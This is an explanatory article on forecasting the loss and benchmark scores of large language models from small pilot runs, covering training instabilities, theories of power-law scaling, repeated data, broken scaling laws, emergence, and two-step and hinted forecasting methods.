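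If Marin's real curves are about as steep as the invented ones are near 2.25 nats, the 0.2% error on Delphi's largest run corresponds to about 10% of the compute, or three weeks of growth at fivefold a year. An error of 1%, the limit that Hall gives for the 129-billion-parameter run, would correspond to 50% to 70% more compute, or three to four months. Both errors are small enough for the forecasts to be useful for planning. The same curve is less reliable for predicting when models will reach a loss that requires thousands of times more compute than the pilot runs.

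### When the run does not go to plan

Researchers fit scaling laws to runs that trained normally, so the laws predict the loss of a run that also trains normally. Large runs sometimes train abnormally, and the most common symptom is a *loss spike*, in which the loss suddenly jumps, then usually falls back over the following steps. If the spikes grow or the loss stops falling back, the run can be ruined.

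This nearly happened to Marin in 2025. After successfully training a model with 8 billion parameters, the team used much the same recipe for one with 32 billion. Hall says they chose the hyperparameters without much testing. Marin's retrospective on the run reports that training behaved as expected for about 70,000 steps, although the loss spiked much more often than at 8 billion parameters. It also spiked more often than in trials of a 70-billion-parameter model, so testing at a larger size had not revealed the problem either. Some outsiders following the run in public thought the spikes were acceptable, while others told the team the run was doomed. The team carried on because the model recovered quickly each time, but the run later became unstable.

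The most important repair was adding *QK norm*, which rescales the numbers a language model uses to compare tokens so that they cannot grow out of control. The Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the loss rose briefly after the change, the spikes disappeared, and the model returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens. Two more problems appeared near the end of training, when the team lowered the learning rate and switched to higher-quality text. A stored mathematics dataset was contaminated, and a flaw in how the software shuffled the data shifted the training loss. The team fixed both and reran this phase.

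The 32-billion-parameter model turned out well, so a forecast of its loss could still have been close. A forecast of when it would be ready would have been less accurate, because a repair during training can restore the loss curve but still delay the model by weeks. This is another reason to treat conditional and dated forecasts separately.

Engineers can use small models to look for some training instabilities before starting a large run. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) found that two instabilities known from large models also appear in small ones if the learning rate is high enough. Remedies used on large models, including QK norm, worked on the small ones too. In some cases, the researchers could also predict an instability before it appeared by tracking how the model's activations and gradients changed with scale.

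Marin used a similar test before its 535-billion-parameter run. Dial describes a small mixture-of-experts model, trained with 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, in which the optimiser also held the size of the token embeddings constant. At the embeddings' normal learning rate, nothing looked wrong, and the largest spike in their gradient was about 6 times the median. Raising that learning rate by a factor of 1.2 increased the largest spike to about 60 times the median. A factor of 1.4 increased it to about 700 times, and the spikes kept growing during training. The team concluded that the normal setting was too close to instability and removed the constraint from the embeddings. The test used less than a hundred-thousandth of the larger run's compute.

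Another fault appeared only in small models trained on far more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio. When Marin's engineers left out a penalty that keeps the model's output scores (logits) from growing too large, the loss diverged in these long runs, so they kept the penalty. Pilots at the compute-optimal ratio might never have shown the problem, even though the main run, with 18 trillion tokens for 23 billion active parameters, is far above that ratio.

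Tests of this kind work best when engineers already suspect a particular mechanism. Dial writes that he worried most about "unknown unknowns", so he used the new hardware as much as possible in the month before the launch and looked through many charts by hand. One fault that turned up was an error in a calculation split across several chips. In about one run in ten, it made the size of the model's last layer collapse about once every 10,000 steps. A pilot of a few thousand steps would usually miss a fault that rare, but the full run would take about 390,000 steps.

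Marin also reduced the risk by keeping its design close to earlier ones. Its two previous mixture-of-experts runs had finished without a loss spike. Dial explains that a very different design would have given up this evidence of stability, so it needed a larger advantage to be worth choosing. Marin's good forecasting record therefore comes from a team that chooses designs partly for their predictability. A company that adopts a new architecture to get ahead of its competitors should expect larger forecast errors.

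## Theory: why the curves are smooth and when they should bend

If a loss curve has stayed straight through all the pilot runs, forecasters can reasonably expect it to stay straight a little further, but they can't tell from those runs where it will bend. If they knew why the loss follows a power law, they could check whether the same cause will still operate in the larger run. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) found at least three explanations in the literature and called the causes poorly understood. Since then, one theory has correctly predicted the slope of loss curves from statistics of the training text, but only for small models.

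### Filling in finer detail

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, treat learning as filling the gaps between examples. Suppose a model has to learn how temperature varies across a map. Each training example gives the right answer at one point, and the model draws straight lines between the points. Halving the distance between neighbouring points takes four times as many examples on a flat map, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. With D examples, the distance therefore shrinks as D^(−1/d). The error from drawing a straight line across a gap grows with the square of the gap, and if the loss is the square of the error, it grows with the fourth power. This gives

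L ∝ D^(−4/d)

Here d is the number of independent ways the data vary. For images, it is usually much smaller than the number of pixels.

To test this, the team had one network generate artificial data with a chosen d and trained other networks on it. The exponents closely matched 4/d. The relation was less clear on real image datasets, where researchers have to estimate d. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) instead fitted an exponent of 0.54 to its chemistry models and used the theory to infer the dimension of the data (about 7, if the numerator is 4). That does not test the theory, because any exponent corresponds to some dimension.

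The same idea has an exact version for linear models, which add up fixed features with adjustable weights. The variation in the data can be divided into independent patterns, ranked by how much of the variation each accounts for. In many datasets the size of the i-th pattern, its eigenvalue, falls as a power law, i^(−(1+a)). If D examples are enough to learn roughly the first D patterns, the loss that remains is the sum of all the others:

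L ∝ Σ i^(−(1+a)) for i > D, which is approximately D^(−a)/a

A power law in the data thus becomes a power law in the loss. In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), the exponent depends on both the inputs and the quantity being predicted. Maloney, Roberts and Sully, in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a related model in which both data and parameters are limited. In their model, the power law in the data covers a finite range, and performance levels off once that range is exhausted.

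### Many skills, learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from the assumption that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, each of which it has either learned or not. A piece might be a fact or a rule for continuing a number sequence. Some are useful far more often than others. Suppose that the k-th most common skill helps with a fraction of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by a fixed amount. A model that has learned the n most common skills still lacks all the rest, so its removable loss is

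L − E ∝ Σ k^(−(1+α)) for k > n, which is proportional to n^(−α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). For data, suppose the network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill. The rarest skill it can learn then has a frequency proportional to 1/D, so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

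Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, separate how common a skill is from how much loss it removes. If the kth skill's frequency falls as k^(−z) and the loss it removes falls as k^(−w), the data exponent is (w − 1)/z. So loss falls quickly with more data when rare skills matter little, but slowly when they are very rare. If the number of skills is finite, the power law eventually ends.

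Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to demonstrate the mechanism. The network receives a string of 100 bits (zeros and ones) and a signal indicating which of 500 subtasks to perform. Each subtask requires the network to determine whether the number of ones in a particular set of three bits is odd or even. Until the network has learned which three bits matter, it does no better than chance, so partial learning helps little. Subtask frequency fell as k^(−1.4), which corresponds to α = 0.4.

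On each subtask, the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped sharply. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss declined smoothly. The arithmetic explains why. If the loss is 1 bit on a subtask the network has not learned and zero on one it has, the averages are:

| Subtasks learned | Average loss (bits) | Further fall when the next one is learned |
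|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.265 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.108 | 0.0014 |
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.0005 |

When the network learns its 101st subtask, it goes from guessing to answering perfectly on it, but the average loss falls by only 0.0005 bits. Random differences between runs would hide a change that small. An accurate forecast of the average loss is therefore almost no help in predicting when a particular skill will appear. To predict that, if the model is right, a forecaster would also need to know how often the skill is useful in the training data.

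The assumption that a skill needs a minimum number of examples has a precedent in *grokking*, or delayed generalisation. A small network trained on a task such as modular arithmetic can memorise its training examples long before it learns the rule and starts to answer new examples correctly.

### Do real language models learn this way?

Michaud and colleagues looked for separate skills in a real language model from Pythia, an open series of models of different sizes. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients meant the model was using the same skill. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. Given the Pythia loss curve, the theory predicts that group size falls with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty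 of at least 0.2. This is compatible with the theory, but the test is weak because the same uncertainty would allow values of α from 0.04 to 0.44.

The Chinchilla law provides another check on the theory, which requires the data exponent to be α/(1+α), where α is the parameter exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues originally published exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. From 0.34, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, which is fairly close to 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law and got 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, but the theory predicts 0.26 for data. Whether the theory passes this check depends on which fit is right.

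For a few individual tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many skills. They also say that learning may simply be gradual, and that some sudden drops could be noise because they trained only one model of each size. Their theory treats skills as independent, although some probably depend on others.

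Outside language, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that the frequencies of board positions also follow a power law in Connect Four and Pentago games played by an AI. The skill model could therefore apply to games, but this finding does not establish that the network learns separate skills.

### Predicting the slope from the text

A better test is to measure the data first and predict the exponent from it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did this for models limited by the amount of training text.

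Their argument concerns how far back a model can look. An earlier word helps to predict the next one only if the model has seen enough text to detect the connection between them, and connections weaken with distance. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−c). In a sample of D tokens, random fluctuations in these correlations have a size of about D^(−1/2). The model can therefore use context up to the distance n* at which the real correlation is as small as the fluctuations:

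n*^(−c) = D^(−1/2), so n* = D^(1/(2c))

More context makes the next token easier to predict. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty about the next token approaches its floor as n^(−g). Putting n* in place of n gives

L − E ∝ D^(−g/(2c))

The team measured c and g for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
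|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, c | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Decay of uncertainty, g | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Cut in removable loss from ten times the data | 35% | 28% |

They then trained small models in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA on different amounts of each text. The fitted exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error, except when the fit on TinyStories included the largest amounts of data. The theory also predicts a separate loss curve for each context length. When the team rescaled the measured curves according to the theory, the curves approximately coincided.

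This is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, but it has two limits. The team had to estimate g from the losses of trained models, because counting every long sequence of words is impossible. A forecaster would therefore need to train at least one good model before using the formula, though different architectures gave nearly the same value of g. The models tested could also use only a few tens of tokens of context, while commercial models handle more than 100,000.

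Networks can show power-law scaling even when their training data has no explicit power-law structure. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments by other researchers that found this in networks trained on random walks.

### What has to stay the same

These derivations assume that the training and test data come from the same source, because the exponent depends on that source. When Bahri and colleagues added random noise to the photographs in CIFAR-10, the exponent changed considerably, but it stayed about the same when they merged the 100 categories of a similar dataset into broader ones. The exponent seems to depend more on the inputs than on the task. A company that changes its mix of training text can therefore change the slope of its loss curve as well as its height, and small runs on the old mix would not reveal the new slope.

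The model family must also keep the property that produced the power law. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a network quickly learns to make good use of any context it can detect. They expect this assumption to fail in shallow networks, which would make the exponent worse. A different architecture could also make the exponent better. On artificial languages with a simple hierarchical structure, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, needed less data than transformers. If a similar advantage exists for real text, a new architecture could make existing forecasts too pessimistic.

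Training must also work well at every model size. In the skill model, a network learns the most useful skills first only if its training is close to optimal. The geometric argument assumes that the model fits all its training examples. A badly tuned run meets neither condition, and the poorly tuned small models in Kaplan and colleagues' study show how such errors can change the slope of the whole line.

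Lastly, the derivations assume that added training data do not repeat earlier data. Training on a text again does not make the rare skills in it more common.

### Repeated data

Developers are starting to run short of fresh text, so large runs increasingly repeat some of their training text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla law assumes the model sees every token once, and that extra passes through the same text eventually add almost nothing and can even do harm. A 2023 formula accounts for the diminishing returns by converting repeated text into a smaller amount of "effective" fresh text. The first few repeats count almost in full, and later ones count less and less.

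Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a more general extension of the Chinchilla law. It counts the examples the model processes, T, separately from the unique examples available, D:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

The three parts of h are penalties for a small model, short training and overfitting. Overfitting means learning peculiarities of the training examples that do not apply to new ones. Repeating the data increases T and so reduces the penalty for short training, but it does not change the penalty for overfitting, which depends on N and D. L is the lowest loss on new data at any point in the run, so the formula assumes that the developer stops training before further repetition raises that loss.

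L₀, the starting loss, is that of a model that has learned nothing. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is the natural logarithm of 32,000, or 10.4 nats. When h is very large, h/(1 + h) is close to 1, so the loss is close to L₀. The Chinchilla law has no such ceiling. With the refitted constants, it gives 15.5 nats for a model of 1 billion parameters trained on a million tokens, which is much worse than random guessing. When h is small and all the data are fresh and plentiful, the new formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

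The overfitting term also implies that there is a best model size for a fixed dataset, even with unlimited compute. As T grows, the second term disappears, and the other two balance when

αa/N^α = γc·N^γ/D^δ

Beyond that size, a larger model has a higher loss. Bryant and Liu observed this with small networks that classify handwritten digits. With 60,000 unique images, the best size was about 250,000 parameters.

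They fitted several formulas to nine collections of runs and tested each formula on held-out runs with either the most compute or the most unique data. Their extended formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests. The Chinchilla formula's error on the highest-compute runs was about 2% for Hoffmann and colleagues' original data but about 17% for models trained repeatedly on TinyStories. The extended formula is still an empirical fit with eight constants, and each fit applies to only one architecture, data distribution and training recipe.

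Pilot runs can easily miss this problem. A small model needs only a small part of a company's text, so it never trains on the same text twice, and its overfitting term is tiny. The full-sized model may need more text than the company has. To measure the effect in advance, the team would have to deliberately limit the data in some of its small runs.

### When the slope changes

On logarithmic axes, some measurements follow one straight line up to a certain scale and then a steeper or flatter one. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe such curves by multiplying the usual power law by an extra factor for each change of slope. With one break, the formula is

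y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where x is the scale, such as compute or data, and y is the loss or error. The break is at x = d. Well below d, the factor in brackets is close to 1, and the slope is c₀. Well above d, the factor is close to (x/d)^(−c₁), and the slope becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is.

With enough breaks, this formula can match almost any smooth curve, so the researchers judged it on held-out runs at larger scales. It was most accurate of five formulas on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. The usual formula, a power law plus a constant, was most accurate on about 5% of each.

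Forecasting a break that has not begun is much harder. The table below shows how far the removable part of y lies below the original straight line when the slope increases by 1 (c₁ = 1).

| Scale relative to the break | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | under 0.01% |
| One half | 33% | 0.01% |
| At the break | 50% | 7% |
| Twice | 67% | 50% |
| Ten times | 91% | 90% |

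A gradual break is already noticeable at a tenth of the scale where it occurs, but a sharp one changes the curve by only 0.01% at half its scale. Repeated runs of the same model can differ by hundreds of times that much, so curves with a sharp break at any larger scale, or with no break at all, would fit the same pilot runs equally well.

Caballero and colleagues showed this with small transformers learning to add four-digit numbers. The curve's slope changed at about 415 training examples. They averaged more than 1,000 runs at each training-set size, but could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation with no noise, they needed points up to 415, almost exactly where the slope changed.

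*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), by a partly overlapping team, extended the formula to several quantities at once, such as model size, data, training steps and learning rate. The extended formula was the most accurate of those compared on 61% of image tasks and 89% of language tasks. It also predicted the later course of training on an odd-or-even task, where networks make no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. But the runs used for fitting still had to lie close to each break.

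These formulas describe changes of slope without explaining them. Their constants are fitted to the curve, so nobody can estimate where a break is until the curve has started to bend. A theory based on the data can predict a break before it appears. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the power law should fail when the distance a model can look back approaches the longest context its design allows, which is known before training starts. They also found that correlations in WikiText decay at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. If the theory is right, the loss curve should change slope once there is enough text for models to use longer context. Their experiments were too small to reach that point.

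## From loss to abilities: controlled studies of benchmark scores

Even if forecasters knew a future model's loss exactly, they would still have to work out what the model could do. Loss and benchmark scores are related, but researchers disagree about how closely, and about how many benchmarks have scores they can forecast from small runs.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Two models with the same loss usually have similar abilities if they trained on the same data, though this does not make it possible to predict what those abilities will be. The main evidence comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues' *LLMs on the Line* (2025). According to Lourie and colleagues' summary of that paper, the relationship holds across changes in model size, hyperparameters, architecture and the way text is split into tokens. Lourie and colleagues rely on this result in their own comparison of pre-norm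 and post-norm designs, where they compared only losses and assumed that abilities would follow.

The same loss no longer predicts the same benchmark scores when the training data changes, because models with the same average loss can have different strengths. Suppose the test text is half prose and half code. One model has a loss of 2.0 nats on prose and 1.0 on code, and another has 1.7 and 1.3. Both average 1.5, but the first will probably write better programs and the second better prose.

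Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between training datasets. Losses on different training data are not comparable, so researchers have to measure every model on a common validation text, and there is no obviously right choice. The paper used published results for models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, both groups of models followed the same curve when the validation text was C4. When it was code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher at a given loss, probably because RedPajama contains code, which lowers a model's loss on code without helping it continue a scene. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when the validation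 text was C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was code.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites another exception, 2023 work by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on other tasks.

### Emergence and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes tasks on which small models score near chance and larger models do far better. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. GPT-3's three-digit addition is an example.

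Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that researchers' choice of metric often creates the jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If it earns credit only when all ten are right, its chance of success is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
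| 0.8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% |

Per-step accuracy rises by the same amount in each row, but more than two thirds of the rise in the final score comes in the last row. Small tests exaggerate the effect. With 256 problems and one attempt at each, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.5 has a 78% chance of scoring zero, even though its true success rate is above zero.

Multiple-choice tests hide progress in another way, because a model earns a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. If that probability rises from 5% to 30% while a wrong option stays at 40%, the score does not change. The probability of the right answer is a *soft metric*, a continuous measure that can improve while accuracy stays at chance.

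This argument explains how a jump can appear without any sudden change in the model. But the jump still matters to users, because a system that completes 35% of its jobs is much more useful than one that completes 0.1%. Forecasts of soft metrics also have to be very precise, because small errors per step compound into large errors in the overall success rate. In the ten-step example, predicting a success rate of 0.88 per step when the true rate is 0.92 gives a predicted overall success rate of 28% instead of 43%.

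Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. Lourie, Hu and Cho point to later work on improvements that remain "stubbornly emergent", and Lourie and colleagues likewise conclude that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but do not eliminate it. In Michaud and colleagues' artificial task, the loss on each subtask dropped sharply, even though loss is a continuous measure. Du and colleagues (2024) link some jumps to thresholds in pretraining loss, above which models perform at chance.

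Two reasonable metrics can also rank weak models differently. *Hinted Scaling Laws* ranked seven models by their average success rate and by the share of questions they solved at least once in 50 attempts. The models scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of very hard expert questions used for the test. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.05, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the two metrics gave identical rankings of seven other weak models.

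### How many benchmarks scale predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho also counted how often the irregular cases occur. They took 46 benchmark tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models, and looked for a smooth relation of the form

score = a·e^(c·loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants for each task. Plotted against e^(c·loss), such a score is a straight line, which a forecaster can extend. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth and predictable way. The researchers sorted the other 28 into five groups:

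- *inverse*: scores fall as loss improves;
- *nonmonotonic*: scores change direction, for example rising and then falling;
- *noisy*: scores improve overall but scatter widely;
- *trendless*: scores show no clear direction;
- *breakthrough*: scores stay flat and then rise quickly, as in emergence.

Some of this irregularity comes from the design of the experiments. Ten of the tasks also appear in DataDecide, the study of 25 training datasets, and three of them behaved differently there. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide because the models' losses were too close together, but it showed one over Gadre and colleagues' wider range of losses.

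The 39% therefore describes one collection of tasks and models, not the probability that the next benchmark will be predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho call these laws unreliable "under current practice" and expect that better measurement methods could help. But a developer cannot assume that a new benchmark will be one of the predictable ones.

Inverse scaling is especially hard to forecast because a smooth trend can point in the wrong direction. In the hindsight neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Accuracy fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, so extending the trend would have predicted an even worse result for GPT-4. But OpenAI's 2023 technical report showed that GPT-4 did far better than its predecessors.

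### Predicting scores directly from compute

A team at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left loss out of the forecast altogether. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on 12 common benchmarks. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they fitted

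−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. If guessing gives 25%, a raw score of 40% becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%.

The formula turns a single power law into an S-shaped curve, in which Q rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. Suppose that Q is 20% at some level of compute and that α is 0.2. Q is then 1.8% at a hundredth of that compute, 8% at a tenth, 36% at 10 times, 53% at 100 times and 67% at 1,000 times.

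OpenAI had used a similar idea for GPT-4. It used models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute to forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Krajewski and colleagues note that the overall trend was smooth, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

To test their own formula, they fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, with errors on individual benchmarks ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Caballero and colleagues' formula with one break had an average error of 2.5 points, though each formula did better on six of the 12 benchmarks.

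Two extensions also worked fairly well. One replaced A/C^α with separate terms for parameters and data, as in the Chinchilla law. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, including some with 160 tokens per parameter. The other predicted how HumanEval scores rise when a model may try each problem several times, with an average error of 2.8 points on held-out cases.

### Do the two results conflict?

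Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Krajewski and colleagues studied a dozen popular benchmarks, while Lourie, Hu and Cho covered a broader set in which odd behaviour was common. Krajewski's team also left out of the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were noisy. This is sensible for fitting a curve, but it removes the runs in which an emergent ability has yet to appear. The team's forecasts therefore begin only after scores on a benchmark have started to rise, and they extend only a short distance.

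The direct method's results also depend on the training data. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series of models on C4 alone. Scores on eight benchmarks rose more than 10 points above chance and fitted the formula well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A law fitted to one data mix therefore doesn't predict scores for another, even at the same compute.

Whether a benchmark seems predictable can depend on the size of the training runs studied. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, excluded Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, because scores did not rise steadily among their small models, which had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues fitted larger runs and predicted Winogrande scores with an error of 1.2 points. They conclude that extrapolation is reliable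 only above a compute threshold that differs between tasks. This is consistent with both results, but a forecaster can find the threshold only by training models beyond it.

### Two-step forecasts

A soft metric can provide a signal before accuracy changes. Bhagia and colleagues used one in a two-step forecast of the scores of two OLMo 2 models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion.

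They first trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two large runs. The larger of those two runs used roughly 200 times as much compute as the biggest ladder run.

The first step predicts the *task loss*, which is the model's average loss on the text of the correct answers, in bits per byte. The team fitted the Chinchilla formula to it, separately for each benchmark. The second step converts task loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

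accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here L is the task loss, and a, b, k and L₀ are fitted constants. For this step the team used about 1,400 saved copies of the models from different points in training. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, because some small models had barely begun to do well. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

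| Benchmark | Predicted score (%) | Actual score (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 59.9 | 61.6 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.9 | 48.6 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.2 | 87.2 | 10.0 |
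| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.7 | 63.8 | 11.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, the second step predicted a score 5.5% too low even when the team gave it the model's real task loss. The first step also overestimated the task loss, so the full forecast was 17.5% too low. The benchmarks with large errors were often those whose scores varied most between neighbouring saved copies of the same run.

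The question format also helped. Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gives to the full text of each answer. In the other common format, the prompt lists all the options and the model must give the letter of the right one. Models cannot do this until they have several billion parameters, so the ladder models would have scored at chance on the same questions.

Bhagia and colleagues found that two steps worked better than one for MMLU and HellaSwag, the benchmarks they cared about most. In Krajewski and colleagues' comparison, however, the direct, one-step power law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two-step methods had errors of 4.4 to 4.7. On ARC-Challenge, a two-step curve fitted the small runs better than the broken power law but extrapolated worse.

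Neither method is clearly better. On HellaSwag, the two-step forecast for OLMo missed by 2.1 points over a distance of 200, while the direct forecast missed by 3.0 points over a distance of at most 6.7. On ARC-Easy, the two-step forecast missed by 10.0 points and the direct forecast by 1.9. The extra step probably helps when small models score near chance and the soft metric provides most of the information. Once accuracy is changing, the extra step mainly adds a second source of error.

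After predicting Delphi's loss accurately, Marin forecast its MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K scores in two steps, first predicting a soft metric and then converting it to accuracy. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, the Delphi models' soft metrics improve smoothly but their accuracy stays near chance, so Marin couldn't use these models to fit the second step. It used stronger models from other developers instead, including Qwen 3 and Llama 3.

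This method assumes that the translation is the same for models trained on different data. It also requires stronger models to exist already, so a company training the most capable model in the world could not use it. When *Hinted Scaling Laws* left out the stronger models and fitted both steps only to the smaller Delphi models, the predicted GSM8K score stayed close to zero, and the error for the largest model was 16 to 24 points.

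### Hinted scaling laws: forecasting from near zero

The Stanford team behind that test proposed making the benchmark easier, by a controlled amount, until small models can score on it. They then measured how accuracy depends on both the amount of help and the size of the model, and extended the pattern to a large model with no help. They used three kinds of hint, each with an adjustable level H:

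- *Truncation* shows the model the first part of a worked solution, with the final answer removed.
- *Masking* shows the whole solution but hides a random share of its words.
- *Logit mixing* adds H times a stronger model's scores for each possible next token to the scores of the model under test.

At H = 0 the benchmark is unchanged. Accuracy rose smoothly as H increased, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. Without hints, Delphi models stayed at the floor on GSM8K up to about 10²² FLOP. When masking left half the words of the solution visible, every model of at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%.

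The team fitted one formula to all the models and hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, F is the minimum accuracy, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve, and the β terms are constants. On the rising part of the curve, hints and compute are interchangeable. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, one unit of H would have the same effect as two units of C, or a hundredfold increase in compute. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP and given one unit of H would score the same as a model trained with 10²² FLOP and given no hints. To forecast a larger model's score, the team sets C to the logarithm of that model's compute and H to zero.

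The hint has to reveal differences between weak models. As a control, the team considered a test that gives the model the right answer with probability H. A model with unaided accuracy a then scores H + (1 − H)a. If every small model has an unaided accuracy of zero, they all score exactly H, so the easier test adds no information. The team proved that no hint whose effect depends only on the unaided score can improve a forecast. A partial solution can reveal differences between weak models because a somewhat better model can make more use of it.

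The team applied logit mixing to Delphi, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the stronger model and giving it the worked solution. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the 10²³ FLOP model's GSM8K score to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast that was 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP to that fit reduced the error only to 12 points.

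Masking and truncation need no stronger model, so the team could also test them on released families such as Qwen and Gemma, using AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. They averaged the two methods' forecasts and compared the average with the ordinary curve in 19 cases, including Delphi. The average was closer to the largest model's score in 17 cases. In one case, the ordinary curve was fitted to only two small Qwen2.5 models and predicted a score near 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. Across all the benchmarks and families, the median error was 21 points for the ordinary curve and 4.3 points for the average.

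These results are promising, but the team already had the large models' scores, so none of the forecasts was pre-registered. The team also excluded families from the main results if all their models scored zero without hints, or all scored above zero. Of the five families, only Delphi was built as a scaling series with a single data recipe.

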